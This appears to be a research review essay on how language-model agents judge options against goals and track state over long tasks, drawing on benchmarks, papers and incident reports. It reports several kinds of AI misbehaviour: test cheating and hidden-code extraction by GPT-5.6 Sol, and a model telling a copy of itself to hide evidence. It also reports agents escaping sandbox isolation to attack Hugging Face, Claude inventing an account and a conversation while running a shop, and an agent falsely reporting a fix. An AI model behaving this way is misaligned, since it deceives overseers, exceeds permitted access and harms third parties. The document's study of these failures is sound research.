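*MacGyver* (2023) tested people and models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 1,683 problems that require an unusual use of an everyday object, such as using a wine bottle as a rolling pin. It distinguishes divergent thinking, which produces unusual uses, from convergent thinking, which finds an efficient way to the goal. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) reused these problems and prompted models to list unconventional uses, then check the solution against physical and practical limits.

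An option passes that check only if it is possible and would be enough to achieve the goal. Lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water is impossible. Walking to the car wash is possible but doesn't get the car washed, so an agent that considers only whether it can carry out a plan will approve the walk. In the storage example, the agent can delete the second copy of the customer files, but whether that serves the goal depends on what the copy contains.

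*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reject plans that can't work. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests for help with tasks such as carrying water with a slotted spoon, refuelling an electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that could lead a model to calculate something, perhaps how many trips the spoon would take. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't supply a plan.

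Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8 per cent of the requests, GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 44.5 per cent. The other nine models ranged from 41.2 per cent (GPT-5.4) to 8.8 per cent (MiniMax-M2.7). On tools that lacked a necessary property, like the spoon, Opus 4.7 passed 30.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 passed 52.8 per cent. Models also passed less often when a request contained more numbers.

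These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the team rewrote the requests until a strong model failed them and kept the ones that worked best as traps. The published rates for Opus 4.7 are also inconsistent, because they imply a total of about 111 per cent across labels when each answer was supposed to get only one.

Models that do well on CORE-100 don't always do well on SaliTrap. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best selectivity on CORE-100 but passed only 14.4 per cent of SaliTrap, tenth out of twelve. GPT-5.4 was ninth of ten on CORE-100 and fourth on SaliTrap. One likely reason is that CORE-100 always offers a workable alternative, whereas SaliTrap gives the model a single plan to help with. An agent needs to be able to pick the better of two plans and to notice when the only plan can't work, and these seem to be different skills.

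Wu and colleagues argue that models have the knowledge they need but fail to apply it. They tested this on cases in which four models had identified the problem but helped anyway. Asked about the physical fact alone, the models answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. High accuracy was to be expected, because the models had already identified the problem in these cases. The test left out answers that never mentioned a problem, which made up 41 per cent of the total for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60 per cent for DeepSeek R1, two of the four models tested. Some of those answers may reflect a lack of knowledge.

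Telling two models to first check whether a task is feasible raised both their pass rates on SaliTrap. But SaliTrap has no feasible requests, so it can't show whether the same instruction would make a model reject options that work, such as using a slotted spoon to lift pasta out of a pot.

### The key that opened nothing

A familiar object can also distract an agent that already has a good plan. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model, move through grids towards a goal square. The agent saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The team generated 300 grids, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from open floors to mazes. They counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest route.

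On average, the agent moved correctly 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It moved correctly every time on open floors and 67 per cent of the time in full mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its accuracy.

Some grids contained a locked door and a key. The agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Then the team removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its incorrect moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key 67 per cent of the time, although an agent with no preference would take that route about half the time.

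Poor prediction is an unlikely explanation, because the agent could see that there was no door and had used keys almost perfectly when they mattered. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that it sometimes followed this association instead of the goal in the prompt. The car-wash mistake follows the same pattern. Walking a short distance makes sense for most errands, just as taking the key makes sense in most games, and the habit persists when the stated goal gives no reason for it.

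This explanation is still a conjecture, and the effect was small. Even with the useless key present, 97 per cent of moves were correct and 99 per cent of runs succeeded. The system prompt also explained what keys do, which the agent may have taken as a hint to collect them. Replacing the key with an invented object, and explaining its use in the same way, would distinguish between the two causes. If the agent collected that object just as often, the familiar meaning of keys couldn't be the cause.

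### A blurred map inside the agent

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to look for a map of the grid in the network's activity just before it began to reason. A small non-linear probe identified about 70 per cent of cells correctly, and 76 per cent at best. A linear probe identified only 39 per cent on the grids where the non-linear one did best. The recovered map placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but showed the walls poorly.

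The team then checked the agent's mistakes against its own decoded map, and found that 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on that map. If the agent relied on the decoded map, more than half of its mistakes came from a wrong picture of the grid and not from pursuing some other goal. This would be a useful way to separate errors about the state from errors about the goal.

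But some of the blur may have come from the probe. At every grid size, the real grid accounted for the agent's moves at least slightly better than the decoded map did, so the agent must have used information that the probe missed. Some wrong moves would also match a blurred map by chance, and the team did not report how many. Changing the network's activity at one layer had no effect on the agent's moves, so the evidence that the agent uses this map is weaker than the evidence for the Othello board. The probes also covered only grids without keys.

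After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy on the map's cells fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while a similar decoder's accuracy on the next move rose from 42 to 66 per cent. The reasoning seems to have turned a rough overview of the map into a specific decision about the next move.

### Training a model to judge proposed actions

Most world models for agents predict what a tool will return. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, argue that this is often wasted effort, because the agent can run the tool and see. Their model, released in September 2026, judges instead whether a proposed action would bring the task closer to completion. It reads the task, the history, and the agent's latest reasoning and proposed action, and gives the action one of three labels:

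- critical, if the action closes an important gap or makes a necessary change;
- exploratory, if it reduces uncertainty or tests a plausible idea;
- noisy, if it is likely to be useless, repetitive, contrary to a constraint or a step in the wrong direction.

In the storage example, comparing the two copies would count as exploratory. Deleting one before comparing them should count as noisy, because the plan rests on an unchecked assumption. The model lets critical and exploratory actions run. Before a noisy action runs, the model replaces both the action and the reasoning behind it with its own version, so the faulty reasoning never enters the agent's history.

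To create the training labels, another language model read complete records of successful runs and labelled each step by what it had contributed. The Agent-Editing World Model then learned to predict the label from what was known before the step. On 3,000 held-out decisions, it scored 70.5 on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and weights the three labels equally. The best general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 59.9. This lead probably overstates the difference in judgement, because only the Agent-Editing World Model had trained on labels made this way.

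Success on real tasks is better evidence. The table shows scores for an agent based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B when different models judged and replaced its actions. The tasks were web research (BrowseComp), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and building software from documentation (Doc2Repo).

| Who judges and replaces actions | BrowseComp | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Doc2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.9 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
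| The agent's own model | 39.3 | 30.7 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.4 | 45.7 | 46.3 |
| Agent-Editing World Model, at random steps | 44.1 | 40.8 | 43.9 |
| Agent-Editing World Model, at steps it labels noisy | 48.1 | 48.3 | 48.9 |

The Agent-Editing World Model was trained from the same Qwen network that the agent uses. Without that extra training, the network made the agent perform worse on two of the three benchmarks when it judged its own actions. Using the trained model to replace actions at random steps produced between a fifth and a half of the full gain, so its rewrites help even when their timing is random. The rest of the gain came from selecting which steps to rewrite.

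Stronger agents benefit less. The average gain across six benchmarks was 13.3 points for an agent with 4 billion parameters and 6.6 points for the agent in the table. Qwen3.5-Plus, a stronger agent, improved from 44.1 to 52.7 on BrowseComp but gained little on command-line and software engineering tasks.

The method has a more basic gap in judging unusual options, because its labels describe steps that agents took in successful runs. An option that no agent tried has no label. The label "noisy" also covers both actions that won't do what the agent expects and actions that will work as expected but don't serve the goal. It signals that the agent should stop, but doesn't indicate whether the agent should inspect the system or reread its instructions.

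### What a better test would vary

The tests so far mostly use everyday errands, puzzles or simple grids, and none of them included GPT-6 Astra. Its success at ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can learn what actions do, but players must discover the goal in those games, so they don't test whether it can judge options against a goal stated in words.

A better test would separate three possible causes of a wrong answer: a bad prediction, a misread goal and simple unfamiliarity. It would have to change one of them at a time. Here is how that could look for the plan to delete the second copy of the customer files, after pointing both services at the first:

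| What the test varies | Stated goal | Do the copies match? | Storage system | Should the agent delete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting version) | Cut the bill, keep all customer data | Always | Familiar | Yes |
| Prediction | Cut the bill, keep all customer data | Not after new records arrive at night | Familiar | No |
| Goal wording | Cut the bill, new records may be lost | Not after new records arrive at night | Familiar | Yes |
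| Novelty | Cut the bill, keep all customer data | Not after new records arrive at night | Invented, with its rules supplied | No |

The agent should give its forecast and its verdict separately. If it predicts that no data will be lost when the copies differ, its forecast is wrong. If it forecasts the loss correctly but gives the same verdict whether or not the company minds losing data, it has misjudged the goal. If it is right about the familiar system but wrong about the invented one, it has trouble with novelty, provided that both versions give it the same facts and need the same number of reasoning steps.

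CORE-100 comes closest to this design because it changes one fact and keeps the rest of the scenario fixed, but it doesn't require a forecast or vary how familiar an option is. The useless-key case also changes one fact (the door is missing), but it has no invented object for comparison.

When Li and colleagues gave a language-model judge the original precondition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where that precondition no longer applied. The same judge made no mistakes when given only the question and the right answer. A test of this kind should therefore grade each version separately, or record what the agent does to a duplicate of the system and check whether the data survive.

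## Do agents keep an accurate picture through a long task?

The car-wash question requires one judgement, but an agent on a long task makes hundreds. Most of them depend on something the agent did or learned earlier, such as the storage agent repointing the service at step 12.

### What should stay fixed and what should change

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) say that an agent should keep a belief until new information changes it. When an observation contradicts its record, the agent should notice, drop the old conclusion and store the new one. It should also keep track of its goal. They say current agents often handle contradictions badly and reword a surprising result until it agrees with what came before. In successful ARC-AGI-3 runs, though, agents later corrected about three quarters of the false rules they had accepted.

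The paper includes a made-up example of a coding agent that has to fix a failing test. The agent runs the test, reads the code and decides that a check on when a token expires uses "less than" where it needs "less than or equal to". It makes the change and reruns the test, which now fails in a different way. Its second edit overwrites part of the first and brings back the original mistake. The agent then reports that it has fixed the test, without running it again.

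Each action might look reasonable on its own, and the agent may have known the code well. It failed because it had no record of its own first edit, and one more test run would have exposed the mistake.

The paper also includes a table that assesses current agents on seven parts of a world model that agents need. It calls agents' causal models "largely absent" and says that agents reconstruct the task at every call. These assessments are the authors' own judgments, based partly on other people's work. They ran no experiment and left the benchmark that would test their ideas to future work. Some of the assessments are also debatable. For example, reconstructing the task at every call does no harm if the agent interprets it the same way each time.

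An agent may fail a long task because it lost facts, forgot the goal or planned badly, and existing scores don't show which. Upreti and colleagues cite TRIP-Bench, whose tasks can take 15 user turns and more than 150 tool calls, and where success was below 10 per cent on the hard subsets. To separate these causes, they propose changing one thing at a time, for example by planting a contradiction or adding steps between learning a fact and needing it.

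### Invalid moves in FLUX

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on FLUX, a game invented for the paper. The game starts with a row of five numbers (2, 1, 3, 1, 2). On each turn, a player doubles one number or halves it, rounding down. Any number that reaches zero disappears. One player, the Shrinker, wins when a single number is left. The other, the Amplifier, wins when the total exceeds 20. If neither has happened after 15 moves, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers are left, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

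GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each played 200 games against a program that had practised for 30,000 games in a simulator. The program won 79.0 per cent and the language models 11.3 per cent. The paper attributes the remaining 9.7 per cent to invalid moves, such as choosing a position that no longer existed. But it also reports that play continued with a random legal move after each invalid one, so it is unclear whether the 9.7 per cent is a share of games or of moves.

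Alaswad and colleagues think the models lost track of the state of the game. But every prompt showed the current row, so the models had no need to remember it. The other players' results against the same trained program suggest a different weakness:

| Player | Games won as Shrinker | Games won as Amplifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Simple rule that looks one move ahead | 0% | 100% |
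| The three language models, on average | 9.3% | 13.3% |

Losing as Shrinker means little, because even the trained program never won in that role when it played against itself. But as Amplifier, a simple rule won every game, while the language models did hardly better than random moves. They sometimes doubled a large number when the total was already close to 20, and sometimes removed a number without seeing that this would let the Shrinker win two turns later. These mistakes look more like failures to work out what a move would do than failures of memory. The team did notice that play got worse as games went on, which fits their explanation better, but they judged this by reading transcripts.

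The paper calls the experiment a case study and warns against general conclusions, and the three models tested are old. A language model wrote the simulator from the rules, so an agent allowed to keep and run that program could have checked every move before making it, as Rodionov's agents did in ARC-AGI-3.

### Knowing what to check

A record of what an agent has seen doesn't show what it hasn't checked. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car about to change lanes with its blind spot unchecked. A simulator may predict that the lane is clear, so the car pulls out. A world model that also keeps a belief (a probability for each possible state of the world) can represent the blind spot as unknown, so the sensible next action is to look.

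The same distinction matters in the storage example, where the true risk of losing data was 26 per cent. Comparing the copies will remove most of that risk if it exists because the copies may differ, but it won't help if the deletion command sometimes corrupts files at random. A simulator that returns only outcomes gives the same 26 per cent in both cases.

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea in three text games where agents have to find things they can't see at first. In ALFWorld, the household game, an agent could ask where an object might be. If there were ten possible places, each started with a probability of 10 per cent, and after the agent had found four of them empty, each of the other six had about 17 per cent. The agents used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in every case they did better when given both these probabilities and a check on whether an action was valid.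 Sonnet gained little in two of the games, which it could nearly always finish without this help, and more in the third, where it saw only part of a grid.

To find out whether memory alone explained the gains, the team built a version that recorded everything the agent had seen. When queried about an object the agent had not found, this version returned only that the agent had not seen it yet. With the two smaller models, the version with beliefs consistently did better than the memory-only version. In another test, some hiding places were much more likely than others. Agents given the probabilities found objects sooner than agents given only a list of possible places, but both groups solved about as many tasks by the end.

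The comparison with memory is less convincing than it seems, because the researchers wrote the beliefs by hand, using their knowledge of how the games place objects. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg, and without the beliefs it searched the fridge, shelves, cupboards and drawers until it ran out of actions. The beliefs gave it a list of the places where the game can put eggs, and it eventually found one in the bin. The memory version didn't have these facts about the game, and a storage agent wouldn't get such a list either. Giving both versions the list at the start would show how much the agents gain from keeping track of uncertainty.

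### How far do agents drift from a goal?

An agent can keep track of the facts and still stop pursuing its assigned goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, gave the agent a goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served one goal at the expense of the other. As the simulation went on, the agent received news reports and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no order to switch.

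The main score compares the agent with itself in a run without such pressure:

$$\text{drift}=\phi_b-\phi_e$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in the undisturbed run, and $\phi_e$ is the share in the test. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift is 0.2. The team ran each test 20 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

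Agents simply told to maximize profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 over 30 simulated quarters, while those told to minimize emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Some of this drift may have been reasonable, since a human manager might also reconsider when a fund's own investors write in to ask for something else. Telling the agents that profit was their only goal and that they should completely ignore emissions greatly reduced the drift.

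Even with clear instructions, agents made mistakes when the goal changed during the task. In a second test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when the first phase lasted 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and roughly 90,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). Its one serious lapse, with a score of 0.72 in the hardest version, was failing to sell stocks left over from the first phase. The other models also erred more by keeping old stocks than by buying the wrong ones. In the storage job, the equivalent mistake would be making a temporary change and never reversing it.

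To find the cause, the team replaced the first phase with filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so the distance from the instruction was not the main problem. When they cleared the conversation but kept the portfolio, drift no longer grew with the length of the first phase. The most likely remaining cause is that the agent tends to continue the behavior in its record, where it was pursuing the other goal. Many of the differences behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

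Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that it is too easy for newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed almost no drift under the original pressure. But when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted doing so across the trading tests.

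The newer agents also made different mistakes. When Arike and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini what goal it was pursuing, it usually named a different or mixed one. Many of the newer agents identified the right goal after a switch and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks. Telling them explicitly that the budget included current holdings helped some models, especially GPT-5 mini, so part of the apparent drift came from an unclear instruction. Investment scores alone can't distinguish a mistake about the goal or the budget from a deliberate departure from the goal.

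Long tasks are often handed to another model or to a fresh copy of the same one. The new agent needs the goal and the facts, but it may be safer without a full record of how the last agent behaved. Reminding an agent of its goal is another simple precaution. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in long conversations levelled off, and that repeating the goal reduced it.

### Claude runs a shop

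In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers in a chat channel. The full history was too long for the model to read at once, so it had tools for keeping notes.

The shop lost money. Claude asked customers to pay into an account it had made up, and reported a conversation about restocking with someone who didn't exist. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claude agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

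Claude understood the objection to discounts, so better predictions would probably not have solved this problem. It may have lost the decision from its notes, or given in to the next customer who asked. Anthropic named memory as a major weakness, but also suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to please.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second phase. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced the old model. The agent now had a customer database, a web browser and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Its instructions also required it to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. These changes overlapped, and customers grew tired of pushing for discounts, so the results don't show how much each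 change contributed.

Another addition was a second agent that acted as chief executive, whose approval was required for financial decisions. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Sun and colleagues found a similar problem when an agent's own network judged its actions.

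The remaining failures mostly involved proposals that the new procedures didn't cover. An employee suggested fixing a price now for a large delivery of onions in January, and both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claude tried to hire that person as a security officer, for less than the minimum wage and without authority to hire anyone. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become the real chief executive. The procedures and records helped with ordinary sales, where the same questions come up every time, but were little help with novel options, because nobody had written down what to check.

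### Research with no test to pass

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents work that is much harder to reduce to a procedure. They took the central questions of two AI papers and asked an agent to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The two papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results.

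Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, with $3,000 for its model calls plus computing credits. It did all the engineering without human help. The original authors still clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had proposed research directions close to theirs, but it tested them on small datasets that it had hand-picked or generated, then presented the weak negative results as substantial findings.

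Several of the failures involved keeping track of a long task. The agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. It spent less than half of its budget for model calls, although it could see the balance and had instructions to use what was left. It also ignored explicit rules about exploration time and paper length.

The agent sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and its own review process never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its existing results, even though it needed new data or a different experiment.

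Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own harness produced nearly all the same failures, so a poor match between Opus and its harness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Can tests and quick feedback replace a good world model?

Agents have done far better on long technical tasks that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues list several successes from 2026. In one, agents beat a human baseline at making a small language model train faster. In another, they improved a method for training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and did better than a limited human comparison. OpenAI also said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues note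 that the claim is missing from the model's 81-page safety report.

Tests can make up for a lot of bad prediction. An agent that is 95 per cent accurate per step, with independent errors, gets through 20 steps without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. If a test after each step catches nine errors in ten, and the agent repairs every error it catches, the chance of an uncorrected error falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent per step:

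$$0.995^{20}\approx 0.90$$

The agent now finishes the job correctly nine times out of ten, even though its predictions are no better than before. Success on long software tasks is therefore weaker evidence of a good transition model than it appears, though this may not matter to someone who just wants the software.

Trial and error still needs some understanding. If one in 20 plausible changes would work and the agent tries them at random, it will need about 20 attempts. That takes 20 minutes if each test runs for a minute, but more than four of the six days that Opus had if each experiment takes five hours. An agent with a better world model saves time by ruling out most of the changes before trying them.

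An agent also has to remember what its feedback showed. The coding agent had a working test but lost track of its own edit, and Claude agreed with the objection to its discounts but soon brought them back. Even when an agent remembers its feedback, it may still have to work out a solution. The agent whose research papers were rejected could see from the reviews what was wrong, but it had to think of a better experiment itself. A failing software test doesn't show the solution either, but an agent can often find one by trying small changes until the test passes, which would not have rescued an experiment with the wrong data.

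A test covers only what its writer thought to measure. Upreti and colleagues cite work showing that the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, sometimes accept incorrect fixes. In the storage example, an agent could check that both services respond and that the bill is falling. Deleting the second copy would pass both checks at noon, but customers' records could still be missing the next morning.

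A company can learn more from feedback by delaying the step it can't undo. It could point both services at the first copy, lock the second against changes and wait a month before deleting it. If a service failed to find a customer's record during that month, the company could restore it from the second copy. But a missing record that nobody needs until the annual accounts would go unnoticed within the month, so somebody still has to predict how long to wait.

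## When an agent takes an option its goal does not support, what has failed?

Suppose the storage agent deletes the second copy of the customer files, and the company loses a night's records. The agent may have wrongly predicted the result because it thought the copies matched. It may have misread the goal because it thought the company would accept a small loss. Or it may have been right about both and deleted the copy anyway.

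The earlier formula for error covers the first two causes but not the third, because it leaves out whether the agent acts on its estimates. Comparing the copies or writing a clearer instruction won't do much to correct an agent that already expects to lose records and knows the company forbids losing them.

### Asking for the forecast and the verdict separately

One way to find the cause is to stop the agent just before it acts, copy the conversation twice and ask one question in each copy. The first question is how likely the deletion is to lose records. The second is whether the company would accept losing records in return for a lower bill. In the storage example, the true chance of loss is 26 per cent and the company would not accept it. If the agent goes on to delete the files, its answers point to the cause:

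| Forecast of losing records | Would the company accept the loss? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | No | The prediction |
| 26% | Yes, if the bill falls | The reading of the goal |
| 26% | No | The choice |

Only the first row clearly fits Marcus's claim that models break instructions because they lack a world model.

The questions should go to copies of the agent because asking the working agent could change what it does. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, usually solved the car-wash problem when it had to state the task first. For the same reason, two correct answers show that the model has the information, but not that it used the information when it chose. It may have overlooked the danger, or considered it and gone ahead. To find out which, a researcher could show the agent its own two answers and let it choose again. If it had overlooked the danger, it should now keep the files.

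A model might also give acceptable answers to direct questions because its training rewarded them, even if it would act differently in practice. The reasoning an agent wrote before it acted is often better evidence than these answers, especially if the developer has not trained the model to keep certain thoughts out of it.

Some bad choices don't fit the table. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), which compares how agents behave after different kinds of training, lists four ways an agent's pursuit of a goal can fail. The agent can set itself the wrong immediate target, or miss information about its surroundings. It can let a local obstacle displace a goal it had understood, much as the agents with the investment fund gradually drifted. It can also skip verification. A storage agent that skipped the comparison might honestly answer that it doesn't know whether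 the copies match. Its mistake was to act without a check that would have taken seconds.

Sometimes the failure is in the instructions. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software agents, distinguishes gaps in the written requirements from gaps in the model of the world that a project relies on. An agent that searches hard for the easiest solution can exploit either gap without intending to deceive. If the company had written only "cut the storage bill", an agent that lost customer records would have followed the instruction. People usually fill such gaps with common sense and knowledge of the organization, but the paper warns that agents can't be relied on to do so.

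### Comparing what a model can do with what it does

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) detected unused ability without asking the model about its beliefs. They measured how well a model did each part of a task separately, calculated from those results how well it should do on the whole task, and compared that with its actual performance. They call the result goal-directedness, meaning how far a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has been given.

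The tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The calculation went like this:

1. Ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, with no other task to do, and record its errors.
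2. Take a set of blocks from the tower task and add errors from that record to their true heights.
3. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest, and note the true height of the tower they make.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The average is the height that the model should reach if it measures as carefully as it can.

The score is

$$GD=\frac{E[R_{\text{actual}}]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{able}}]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

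Here *R* is the result, such as the height of the tower, and *E* is its average. The three averages are for what the model did, random choices, and what the model should be able to do. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

For a simpler worked example, suppose a model has to pick the taller of two blocks, which are 10 and 9 cm tall. Random choice gives an average of 9.5 cm. When measuring is its only job, the model measures each block ten times and averages the readings. With that much care, it would pick the taller block 99 per cent of the time, for an average of 9.99 cm. In the actual task, it measures each block only once. It then picks the taller block 77 per cent of the time, for an average of 9.77 cm:

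$$GD=\frac{9.77-9.5}{9.99-9.5}\approx 0.55$$

Another model might take only one measurement even when measuring is its only task. It would also average 9.77 cm, but its score would be 1. The score therefore separates ability from effort only if the model tries hard on the small tasks, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge they assume.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, mainly on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro identified what the task required but didn't do it. It measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without taking any more.

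In another task, models had to build two towers of nearly equal height while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random. None did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower to specification but did no better than other models on the whole task, so its score was lower. The length of the conversation didn't explain the shortfalls. A prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level expected from its measuring ability.

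A low score doesn't show why a model held back. The model might not understand how the parts of the task fit together, although the researchers read the logs and found that this was rarely the problem. It might also be following a habit from training, such as keeping answers short or finishing quickly. For a company that wants careful work, that habit would act as a conflicting goal that the company never set.

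Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on models from 2026. The original team tried some models trained to reason at length, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. In the closest later work, a grid-world study, Arghal and colleagues compared an agent's moves with a map decoded from its internal activity. On grids with few walls, 88 per cent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map were accurate, but in full mazes only 37 per cent would have been. Errors in the map therefore do not explain most of the mistakes in mazes. Wrong moves are also more likely to fit the decoded map by chance on grids with few walls, because these usually have many shortest routes.

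### Agents that cheat on tests

The block experiments detected models that did too little, but an agent can also go beyond what its user allows. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in those tests the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. The goal-directedness score would not detect this kind of failure. An agent that tampered with the record of its tower's height could score above 1, and Everitt and colleagues would take that as a sign that they had misjudged its abilities.

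METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

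METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating:

| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
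| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Counting cheating as failure, its standard method, scores a model that could have solved the task honestly the same as one that couldn't. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

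Cheating of this kind is evidence that a model understands its surroundings, because to exploit a bug in a test, the model has to find out how the test works and predict how it will respond. It is harder to tell from the cheating rate whether GPT-5.6 Sol also knew it was breaking the rules. A model that uses a strategy the task explicitly rules out has either misread the task or ignored the rule. When the instructions don't mention a bug, the model might think that using it is fair. METR doesn't report asking the model which of its methods the task allowed, and it notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat.

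There is some evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol knew it was misbehaving. METR says that the model concealed misbehavior, and that the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. A model seldom has a reason to hide something unless it expects an objection. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's safety report also acknowledges cheating.

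METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR would worry more if a later model cheated much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. Such a model could also give misleading answers to the two questions about the storage files. METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

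### The attack on Hugging Face

A larger incident in July 2026 left a much fuller record of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. The instructions made clear that agents should use only that weakness and would fail if they used another approach. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 joined in, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its systems and gained access to private records.

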